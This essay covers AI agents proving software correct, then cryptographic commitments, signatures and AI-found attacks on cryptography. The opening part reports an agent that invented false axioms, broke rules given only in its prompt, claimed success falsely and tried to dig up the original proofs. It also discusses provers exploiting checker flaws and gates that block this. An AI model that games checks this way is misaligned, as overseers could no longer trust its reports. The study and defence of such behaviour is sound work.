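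An early version of the agent worked on curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. Sun and colleagues removed the proofs from an existing verified copy, leaving 1,178 gaps. The agent filled most of them over 451 rounds, which took 52.2 hours and cost $1,452, and reported success on 97.1% of the library's verification conditions.

A manual audit found 16 false successes. Eleven proofs relied on axioms that the agent had invented, ten of which were false for some inputs. In the other five cases, the agent had completed one proof but broken others elsewhere in the library. The 11 proofs are only about 1% of the original gaps, but even one false axiom can make false statements provable. One of the invented axioms stated that any byte string of a certain length is the compressed form of any point on the curve, which implies that all byte strings of that length are equal, a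 contradiction.

The agent didn't need to cheat on these proofs, since the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements in fresh sessions, for a total of $45. Sun and colleagues blame long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record of the work. Every invented axiom they traced came from such a session.

Sun and colleagues gave the agent three rules: don't change the specification, don't add axioms, and don't break other modules. A program enforced the first, and it held for all 451 rounds. The other two appeared only in the prompt, and the agent broke both. Sun and colleagues concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is a check that the surrounding software runs itself. The comparison suggests that enforcement made the difference, but it comes from one campaign with three rules, and the agent might have been less likely to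 break the first rule even without a gate.

The final system has eight gates:

| Gate | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Admit count | A round that leaves as many gaps as before |
| Axiom drift | New axioms |
| Specification drift | Any change to the specification under proof |
| Sibling check | Edits that stop another file from verifying |
| Tooling drift | Changes to the verifier's settings or the surrounding software |
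| History recovery | Commands that read source code from the project's history, where the original proofs may remain |
| Frozen edit | Changes to files the agent must leave alone |
| Forbidden construct | Other ways of making Verus accept a claim without proof |

Some gates make up for weaknesses in others. For example, the axiom gate checks only for new names, so an agent could get past it by rewriting an existing axiom. In the main experiment, the gate on frozen files prevents that.

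For that experiment, people supplied the program, the guarantees to callers of its public functions, and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. The agent had to write the rest of the proof, including the internal specifications. A weak internal specification can't weaken the final claim, because Verus still has to derive the fixed public guarantees from it, and that derivation fails if the specification is too weak.

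The agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, finished in 11.4 hours and cost $467. A fresh installation of Verus verified the whole library with no errors, and the result contained no gaps and only the 48 axioms already in the trusted library. A second Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, also succeeded but took 62.3 hours. It then verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher from another library, RustCrypto, in 15 minutes.

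Sun and colleagues also ran Claude Fable 5 on the main task without CryptoProver's gates, search tools or control program. It stopped after 7.4 hours and claimed to be finished, but seven errors remained. Because all three were missing, we can't tell from this run how much the gates alone contributed. The researchers developed the gates on curve25519-dalek, chose both libraries partly because they suited the experiment, and did too few runs to estimate a success rate. The gates catch only the kinds of cheating that someone has thought to check for.

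Proofs that pass separately can fail when combined, even if no agent cheats. To save time, Sun and colleagues split a file of 23 lemmas among several agents, which proved 11 of them separately. Verus rejected the combined file because some of the lemmas relied on one another in a circle. Each proof had passed on its own because Verus lets a proof use the statement of an unproved lemma.

### Stumbling on a flaw or looking for one

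A prover may stumble on a flaw in the checker and have training reinforce the trick, or it may seek a flaw by investigating how the checker works in order to get a bad result accepted. Both can produce the same invalid proof, so we can't tell from the proof alone which happened.

Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would help show whether it stumbled on the trick. If it did, early copies should almost never use the trick, and its use should rise after the first accidental reward. Another test is to give the finished model a checker with a different flaw and no further training. A model that has only memorised the trick should keep trying it, while one that looks for flaws might submit small false statements to see what passes, or read the code that assigns the score. A record of the model's reasoning and commands could show directly which it is doing.

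In the DeepSeek case, the smaller model seems to have found the exploit by accident, since it appears to have repeated one trick. A commenter in Rute's discussion said that any model trained this way will use an exploit it finds, because "as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs". The suspicious PutnamBench results came mainly from the mode in which the model wrote proofs directly, so there may be no written reasoning to check this explanation against.

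CryptoProver's invented axioms are harder to interpret. The agent broke an instruction not to add any, but ten of the 11 were false, which suggests that it hadn't thought carefully about what it was assuming. In the run without CryptoProver's controls, the logs record 38 attempts to look through the project's history and five to fetch material. The sandbox blocked them all. The agent may have been looking for the original proofs, but coding agents also read a project's history for ordinary reasons. To tell which it was, one would have to read the commands and what the agent wrote around them.

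Models can look for flaws when asked, as Claude did in Tristan Stérin's search for proofs of False. That search doesn't show how often a model would look for flaws when asked only to prove a theorem.

### How many accepted proofs hold up?

Most of the released proofs that people have rechecked are valid. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined 635 miniF2F proofs from two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained a "sorry" or used an axiom beyond Lean's standard ones and those for trusting the compiler. When they disallowed the compiler axioms, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed. The other 11 failed because they used native evaluation, which relies on the compiler, but they were not necessarily wrong.

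Ren and colleagues originally reported that DeepSeek's model solved 439 miniF2F problems, 217 from the test set and 222 from the validation set. The audit covered only 438, possibly because DeepSeek had withdrawn the faulty proof that Lean users found. One bad proof in 439 is about 0.2%. On PutnamBench, at least 15% of the smaller model's 13 extra solutions were invalid if they included the two printed proofs. This fits the expectation that exploits make up a larger share of successes on harder problems, although the numbers are tiny.

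Yang and colleagues also looked for proofs from a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2. The files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, each with a "sorry" in place of a proof, so nobody can recheck its reported score from them.

Other evidence comes from benchmarks that require every solution to pass comparator. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led Lean's public leaderboard in November 2026 with 264 solved problems. Its solutions include formal proofs of major known theorems, such as Milnor's result that exotic seven-dimensional spheres exist. The leaderboard links to public proofs, so outsiders can check them with other kernels.

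*FormalQualBench*, a benchmark from the company Math Inc., contains theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Its instructions allow only the three standard axioms, but they install version 4.28.0 of comparator and leave the second kernel off, so anyone who follows them relies on a kernel that still has the Collatz bug. The instructions don't include counts of the theorems AI systems have solved or the invalid proofs comparator has rejected.

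Nobody can estimate from these cases how often AI provers try to exploit a checker. That would require counts of all attempts, including rejected ones, but leaderboards and released collections mostly show successes. The three faulty DeepSeek proofs don't give a rate for training either, because outsiders saw only a selection of what the model wrote. The number of unnoticed exploits is also unknown. Developers could help by publishing how many proofs passed their fast checks but failed a stricter one, along with the total number of attempts and the difficulty of the problems.

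## What do hash commitments and signatures establish about a machine's output?

Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it or when, but users sometimes need to know who produced an output or when. A company that claims its AI system predicted an election has to show that the prediction came before the result, and someone who downloads a model needs to know that nobody altered it on the way. Commitments and digital signatures, which usually rely on hash functions, can help with both.

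### What a hash function has to resist

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of almost any size into a digest of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Write H(m) for the digest of m. Cryptographers want three things to be infeasible:

- Finding a preimage: given only a digest d, find any m with H(m) = d.
- Finding a second preimage: given m, find a different m′ with H(m′) = H(m).
- Finding a collision: find any two different messages m and m′ with H(m) = H(m′).

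Collision resistance is a stronger requirement than second-preimage resistance, because anyone who can find second preimages can also find collisions. Which one a user needs depends on who might cheat. If a user records the digest of a trusted file and later downloads a copy, an attacker needs a second preimage to substitute another file. If an untrusted producer wrote the file, the producer needs only a collision, because they could have prepared two versions with the same digest in advance.

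### Committing to an answer

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, and its owner wants to commit to the answer today and reveal it next month. If the owner publishes the hash H("yes"), anyone can find the answer by computing H("yes") and H("no") and seeing which one matches. A four-digit answer has only 10,000 possibilities, which a computer can try almost instantly.

The owner can prevent this by choosing a random value r of 256 bits and publishing

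c = H(r ‖ m),

where m is the answer and ‖ means joining the two strings. To open the commitment, the owner reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. In the notation C(S, x, e), x is m, e is r, and S requires r ‖ m to hash to c.

The commitment is binding because opening it to two different messages requires a hash collision. If the owner could reveal either (r, m) or (r′, m′), with m and m′ different, then r ‖ m and r′ ‖ m′ would be different strings with the same digest. This argument assumes r has a fixed length. Otherwise the owner could hash the string "8317" and later claim either that r was "83" and the answer 17, or that r was "831" and the answer 7.

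It is hiding because someone checking the guess "yes" must also guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. Strictly, hiding requires more than the three kinds of resistance above. A function that output the SHA-256 digest followed by the last bit of its input would still resist preimages and collisions, but it would reveal the last bit of m. Cryptographers therefore usually prove hiding by treating H as a random function, an idealisation that SHA-256 seems to fit well enough here.

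*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an insurance company that passes an audit of its private AI model. Customers want to know that the company still uses the audited model, so the company commits to it during the audit. A further cryptographic proof can show that each answer came from the committed model without revealing the model. But in the workflow the paper describes, the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could tailor a model to the audit and commit to that one.

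### A million records under one digest

One digest can also commit the owner of a large collection of records, such as every answer an AI system gave last year, and still let the owner reveal a single record later. The usual method is a Merkle tree. With 2^20 (1,048,576) records, the owner hashes each record, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 digests. After 20 rounds of pairing, one digest remains, and the owner publishes this root.

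To prove that a record belongs to the collection, the owner supplies the record and the digest it was paired with at each of the 20 levels. The user hashes the record, combines the result with the 20 digests in turn, and checks that the final result equals the root. The proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, compared with about 34 million bytes for the digests of all the records. Doubling the collection adds only 32 bytes to the proof. If the contents are easy to guess, each record needs its own random r.

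### Signatures

A commitment doesn't identify its maker, so users who need to know the source rely on digital signatures. A signature scheme has three algorithms:

- Key generation produces a secret key sk and a matching public key pk.
- Signing uses the secret key to compute a signature s = Sign(sk, m) on a message m.
- Verification computes Verify(pk, m, s) and answers accept or reject. It accepts every signature made with the matching secret key.

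Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest gave the standard definition of unforgeability, which is based on a game. The attacker knows the public key pk and can ask for signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a new message, one they never asked to have signed, even if it is gibberish. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

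The definition assumes that the secret key stays secret. The user also has to know whose public key it is, because an impostor's signatures verify under the impostor's own key.

### First Proof's encrypted answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI systems consisting of ten questions from their own research. They had solved the questions but said they had never posted them online. They put encrypted answers on the project's website and promised to release the answers on 13 February, about a week later.

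The encryption stopped people and AI systems from reading the posted answers during that week. It could also show that the organisers had their answers before any attempts arrived, if somebody kept a copy of the encrypted file and it could be decrypted in only one way. Some ciphers don't guarantee a single decryption. With a one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length, the owner can later invent a key that turns the file into any other message of that length, which a hash commitment would prevent.

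Encrypting the answers could not hide what was already public. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the organisers' own tests produced correct AI proofs for only the ninth and tenth problems, and that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A sketch of a proof for the first problem had survived in an archived copy of a team member's website, though the models still failed to fill its gaps. The organisers had also tried the questions on commercial models beforehand with data sharing for training turned off, but Google still kept such chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

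The encryption also could not show how much people had helped. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked the model to clarify proofs after expert feedback, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February, around when the answers were due to be released. The posting time alone can't show that the attempts were finished before the answers came out, but a digest published earlier can.

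Experts still had to judge the attempts. OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, then decided it was wrong. According to Harvard FAS, some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

The organisers dealt with most of these problems by controlling the test more tightly. For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all four AI systems themselves, with no human input (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). For the preliminary tests, they used services that promised not to retain data, and they dropped two candidates after those tests turned up published results that made the problems easy. At least two experts graded each anonymised solution, and seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. In the third batch, in October, the best system solved nine of ten. First Proof (2026) plans another round for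 January 2027.

Other mathematicians have used encryption in the same way. Ramanujan Machine (2026) ran a challenge in July that mixed unproven formulas with formulas whose proofs the organisers knew but kept encrypted at first.

### Test sets and forecasts

Developers of AI benchmarks can commit to a secret test before anyone takes it. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a medical physics benchmark, gives a SHA-256 digest that fixes the details of its 1,200 test items, which a program generates from a secret 32-byte key. Digests of the accompanying software fix the wording and the grader. If the items later become public, outsiders can check that nobody replaced hard items with easy ones after seeing a model's score. The digests can't show that the questions are good or that nobody leaked them. If the items leak, the developers can generate a new test from a new key.

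Broader schemes are still proposals. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) recommends that a network of reviewers commit to digests of tests and answers before publication. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) would also require developers to freeze their AI systems and commit to them before the exam, because secret questions don't stop a developer from disclosing results selectively.

If an evaluator sends secret test questions through a company's ordinary interface, the company can read them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that even a service that keeps no logs could leak the questions by accident. It proposes running the test inside a hardware enclave, a protected environment on a processor, so that the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the company never sees the questions.

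Committed forecasts need much less infrastructure. A forecaster posts the commitment c before the event, then reveals the forecast and the random value r afterwards. The practice is mostly informal, because anyone with a hashing program and a public account can do it.

### Signed models, logs and media

Signing a model's weights lets users detect a substituted or damaged copy. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, launched a tool for this in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as suitable for models of any format and size. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format that lists every file in a model with its digest and covers the whole list with one signature, so an attacker can't pair genuine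 weights with an altered configuration file.

By July 2025 NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle had adopted the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) describes maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing and lists further standardisation as future work.

NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so a valid signature shows that a download matches what NVIDIA released. If somebody had tampered with the training data earlier, NVIDIA would still have signed the resulting model. The signature protects only users who check it, and people who use a model through a website can't check it because they never receive the weights.

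A transparency log helps people notice signatures that shouldn't exist. It is a public list, usually built as a Merkle tree, whose operator can prove that each new version contains all the old entries unchanged. Sigstore is a signing service that records signatures in such a log, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how to sign a model and verify it against the signer's claimed online identity. If someone takes over a developer's account and signs a malicious model, the developer can find the entry. The log doesn't block the signature, and it helps only if somebody monitors it. An operator could also show different lists to different people, so outsiders need to compare the root hashes they receive. The most established logs record the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Chrome and Safari reject public certificates without evidence of logging.

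For images, video and sound, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, along with a digest of the content. OpenAI has added these records to images from its generators since 2024. If someone alters the image, it no longer matches the record. But anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't carry it over, so a missing record doesn't show whether an image came from a camera or an AI system.

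### Truth, understanding and dates

Neither a hash commitment nor a signature is evidence that the content is true or of good quality. A commitment to Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would open just as correctly as a commitment to a valid proof. A signature also does not show that the signer understood the content. A mathematician can sign a 249-page manuscript without reading it, and a release program can sign thousands of files that nobody has opened.

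A commitment c = H(r ‖ m) doesn't show when it was made. Someone who already knows the result of an election can compute c today and claim that it is a year old. Writing a date inside m doesn't help, because the author can write any date. To prove its age, the author has to publish c somewhere that outsiders can date and the author can't edit, or send it to a timestamping service, which signs c together with the time. Either method shows that the message existed by the recorded time, but it could be much older.

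### Opening only the winner

A forecaster can also make many commitments and reveal only the successful one. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about next year. The number of possible sequences of answers is

2^10 = 1,024.

The forecaster commits to all 1,024 sequences, each with its own r. When the year ends, exactly one sequence is right on every question. The forecaster opens that commitment and doesn't mention the other 1,023. The opened commitment is genuine and its date is correct, but the forecaster needed no knowledge of the future.

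If each forecaster could commit to only one sequence of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, a perfect sequence would be strong evidence of skill. Someone who guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Someone who is right 90% of the time, independently on each question, has a chance of 0.9^10, or about 35%, which is roughly 357 times as high. But someone who has committed separately to all 1,024 possible sequences can always reveal a perfect one, so revealing it is no evidence of skill. Even committing to 100 different sequences gives a guesser about a 10% chance of having a perfect one to reveal.

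The forecaster could even put all 1,024 sequences in one Merkle tree and publish only its root. Proving that the winning sequence was in the tree would take ten digests, or 320 bytes. A careful reader would notice from the proof's length that the tree could hold 1,024 sequences, but separate commitments posted from different accounts would not reveal how many there were.

The defence is to fix the number of commitments in advance or require the forecaster to open all of them. Either rule needs a register that the forecaster doesn't control and a way to stop one person from registering under many names, such as a signature tied to a verified identity.

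AI companies can select their successes in the same way without cryptography. When OpenAI released its ten proofs in August 2026, it claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 1,000 problems in total, each of the ten successes would have cost up to $200,000.

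A valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed, but the number of failures affects what the proof shows about the AI system's ability. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", so their benchmark fixes both the problems and the budget. They gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems and $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

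OpenAI did give the total number of problems for its October release. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the claimed success rate at 372 out of 4,000 problems, or about 9%, well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, so the claimed rate for full solutions is about 6%.

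## What would it take to forge a commitment or a signature?

A forger wants to open a commitment to a second message, or to get a signature accepted on a message the key's holder never meant to sign. The forger can attack the mathematics or the checking program, obtain the secret key, or mislead the signer about what they are signing. Attacks on the mathematics are usually the hardest, but they could affect everyone who uses the scheme.

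### The birthday bound

The simplest way to find a hash collision is to hash many different messages until two digests match. Suppose digests are n bits long and behave like random values. Any two messages then match with probability 1/2^n. Since q messages form q(q − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of matches is about

q²/2 × 1/2^n = q²/2^(n+1).

After q = 2^(n/2) hashes, the expected number of matching pairs is about one half, and the chance of at least one match is about 39%. A collision therefore takes roughly 2^(n/2) hashes, far fewer than 2^n. Cryptographers call this the birthday bound because the same reasoning gives a group of 23 people, who form 253 pairs, about an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

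For SHA-256 the bound is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38 hashes. At 10^21 hashes a second, roughly the speed that the whole Bitcoin network reached in 2025, this would take

3.4 × 10^38 / 10^21 = 3.4 × 10^17 seconds,

which is about 11 billion years. Finding a preimage by trial and error would take about 2^256 hashes, or 2^128 times as long again.

The figure for preimages assumes that nobody can guess the input. On 29 November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain, posted a hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper without adding a random value. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the title was public by 7:10 the next morning. Somebody presumably found it by hashing guesses.

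### Two hash functions that failed

The 11-billion-year estimate also holds only if no method is faster than trying random inputs. Nobody has proved this for SHA-256, and it turned out to be false for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1.

MD5 has 128-bit digests, so its birthday bound is only 2^64. Hans Dobbertin found a weakness in its core in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced full collisions in 2004. In 2008 Marc Stevens and other researchers used a more powerful attack, a chosen-prefix collision, to create a fake certificate authority. eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* describes this attack. Browsers trust certificate authorities to vouch for websites' keys. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes endings that give both messages the same digest. Most signature schemes sign a message's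 digest, so a signature on a harmless message is also valid for a harmful one with the same digest.

Some software still accepted MD5 signatures in 2012, when researchers discovered Flame, a spying program aimed at the Middle East. Fillinger and Stevens explain in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that Flame spread through Windows Update with a forged Microsoft signature. The Dutch research institute CWI found that Flame's makers had used an unknown variant rather than the published attack. The variant may have been in development before June 2009. The slides *analyzing the md5 collision in flame* suggest that the forgery probably cost 10 to 100 times as much as the 2008 attack. Microsoft revoked the certificates involved in June 2012, about 16 years after Dobbertin's warning.

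SHA-1 has 160-bit digests, so its birthday bound is 2^80. Cryptographers proposed a theoretical attack in 2004, and researchers from Google and CWI produced the first collision in 2017. ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* puts the cost at $110,000 of rented computing and notes that the collision came three years earlier than experts had expected. The main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, also in 2017.

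Chosen-prefix collisions took a little longer. *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions Application to Full SHA-1* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2019) cut the estimated work from 2^77.1 operations to between 2^66.9 and 2^69.4, a reduction by a factor of at least 200. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin carried out an improved version of the attack, making two encryption keys with different owners' names such that anyone who vouched for the first key unknowingly vouched for the second too. The modern version of GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, then began to reject SHA-1 signatures, but Leurent and Peyrin noted that its older version still used SHA-1 by default to vouch for identities.

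*SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) concluded that SHA-1 signatures offered virtually no security. Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, thought this was overstated, because the attack took two months and about $75,000. He was right that few attackers would spend that much to forge most signatures, but a forged signature on a software update could easily be worth it.

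These attacks don't help a forger replace a document that an honest person has already signed. That would take a second preimage, and nobody has published a practical way to find one, even for MD5. The attacks also need room for several hundred bytes of filler, so they could work on a commitment to a long document but not on a commitment to "yes" or "no" with a 32-byte r.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer large enough to run the known attacks would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most common kinds, but would leave SHA-256 mostly intact.

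An RSA public key includes the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor the product can compute the secret key. In an elliptic-curve scheme, the public key is a point Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve and the secret number d is how many copies of G are added together. Computing Q from d is quick, but for a 256-bit curve the best published method of finding d from Q on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps.

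In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems by finding a repeating pattern. For elliptic curves, take the function

f(a, b) = aG + bQ.

Because Q = dG, raising a by d and lowering b by 1 leaves f unchanged: f(a + d, b − 1) = f(a, b). A quantum computer can evaluate f on a superposition of many inputs and extract this pattern, which reveals d.

Nobody knows of a similar pattern in SHA-256. The best general quantum search, Grover's algorithm, would reduce the work of finding a preimage from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, and most of those steps must run one after another. Another quantum algorithm could in theory find collisions in about 2^85 steps, but it needs an enormous quantum-accessible memory, so it is unlikely to beat ordinary computers in practice.

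By contrast, the attack on elliptic curves takes millions of steps. Researchers measure the resources it needs in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units each made of many physical qubits, and in Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive basic operations. In October 2025, Gu, Ye and colleagues estimated in *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* that breaking P-256, a curve used across the web, would take about 4,300 logical qubits arranged on a flat grid. Five months later, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gave two designs for attacking Bitcoin's curve, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million (about 2^26) Toffoli gates, and the other with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The two papers assume different hardware, so the drop in qubits overstates the progress made in those five months.

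Estimates of how many physical qubits are needed depend heavily on the machine. *Brace for impact* (2025) cites a design that would break a 256-bit elliptic curve in about nine hours with 126,133 "cat qubits", a type that resists one kind of error by design. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in May 2025 that fewer than a million noisy qubits could break RSA with 2048-bit keys in under a week, down from his 2019 estimate of 20 million. A November 2026 paper used AI-assisted optimisation to make the RSA attack more efficient still, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

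Proof checkers can now help confirm such estimates. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), a framework for AI agents that design quantum algorithms, includes theorems that bound the number of operations in complete attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256, each of which succeeds with at least 99% probability. The RSA theorem applies only if the two primes meet a mild condition. These proofs can establish how many operations an attack needs, but not when anyone will build a machine that can perform them.

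Existing quantum computers are far from that. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) gives 15 as the largest number that one has factored "without cheating". Cloudflare warns against waiting for that record to improve because, even by conservative estimates, quantum computers would break RSA-2048 less than three years after they first outperform ordinary computers at factoring.

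An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a machine exists. Signatures are safer in this respect, because a forger can't fool anyone until then. After that, a forger could produce a signature that appears to be decades old. An old signature would remain good evidence only if something else, such as a digest published earlier, showed that it predated the machine.

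### Replacing the signatures

In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published two signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes ML-DSA as the primary standard and SLH-DSA as a backup based on different mathematics. A third, FN-DSA, was still a draft in May 2026.

ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. In the simplest hash-based scheme, the signer picks two random values, a and b, publishes H(a) and H(b), and later reveals a to sign the bit 0 or b to sign the bit 1. To forge the other bit, an attacker would have to find a preimage of the other hash. Each pair of values works only once, so SLH-DSA uses Merkle trees to combine a vast number of keys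 into one. This makes its signatures large, with the smallest taking 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA and 64 for P-256.

US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 and the rest by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain's deadlines for high-priority and remaining systems also fall in 2031 and 2035.

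Encryption has moved to post-quantum algorithms much faster than signatures have. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports Cloudflare's figure that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network uses post-quantum encryption, but websites still need new certificates before their signatures are equally safe from quantum attacks. Chrome's developers plan to use a compact certificate format based on Merkle trees and expect certificate authorities to offer it in early 2027. Devices are harder to upgrade. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that the algorithms that check a device's built-in software may be difficult to change once the device is in use, so buyers who choose the wrong device now may have to replace it later (The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026).

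### Attacks on schemes by AI systems

In March 2026, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* still claimed that language models could not attack the mathematics of cryptography, but this was clearly out of date four months later.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 191 tasks, most of them based on schemes that had entered NIST's competitions. The models had to submit a program that won a formal security game, and the researchers reran each program with fresh random values. This test was itself a fixed authority, so a plausible argument that a scheme was weak did not count. The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and 6 to 12 of the 142 schemes for which the researchers knew of no practical attack. Two models independently found an apparently new way to recover the full secret key of SpoC,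 an encryption scheme. But the models were far from solving a separate set of widely used ciphers, which had been weakened just enough that an attack exists in theory.

That same month Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. The model worked for 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000 on a scheme that experts had studied for more than two years. The model also improved the best attacks on the cipher AES, when reduced from 10 rounds to 7, by a factor of 200 to 800, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Neither attack affects a system in use.

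In autumn 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy showed that an attacker could forge RSA signatures without finding the secret key. The attacker must first get the key's holder to process a huge number of chosen values without padding, the extra data that ordinary signature schemes add. For 1024-bit keys, the attack took about 1,380 years of work by a single processor core, compared with at least 500,000 to factor the key. The researchers wrote the code by hand, without AI (Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации*, 2026).

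In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers from the same two places, found that some padding doesn't protect a signature if the attacker controls about half of the padded block. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports a 1,600-fold improvement on the best earlier attack, but in a test on a 1024-bit problem that people had already solved, the new method cut processor time only by a factor of 3.5. The article's title wrongly claims that the agents broke old encryption in seconds. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

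The new standards have come under attack as well. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with an unreleased Claude model, for some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. It beats earlier methods only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA (IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*). Anthropic still said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice (The Block's *A complete nothingburger*, 2026). SLH-DSA is unaffected (Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*). The panel recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics. For example, if a checker requires valid signatures from both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA,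 a forger has to break both.

Other discoveries remain secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the affected schemes and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

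Several cryptographers suspected P-256, and within days Google and Mozilla announced they were moving away from it. From 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning for any website whose certificate depends on a certificate authority's P-256 key (Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*). Just over half of the web certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break the curve in practice. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check. People trust a signature scheme mostly because capable people have tried to break it in public and failed, and that is weaker evidence if the most capable attackers keep their results private.

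### Faulty checkers

Even when a signature scheme is sound, a bug in the program that implements it can let an attacker forge signatures. An elliptic-curve signature consists of two numbers, and the standard requires the checker to reject a signature if either is zero. When Java's developers rewrote the signature-checking code for version 15, released in 2020, they left out that test. Java then accepted a signature with both numbers zero for any message and any public key. Neil Madden of the security company ForgeRock reported the bug, and Oracle fixed it in April 2022 by restoring the test.

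AI systems are good at finding bugs like this. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a library much of the internet relies on, fixed 12 flaws that an AI system built by the company AISLE found. Some dated back to 1998 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*, 2026). AISLE sells security software, but the OpenSSL Foundation confirmed the flaws and praised the reports.

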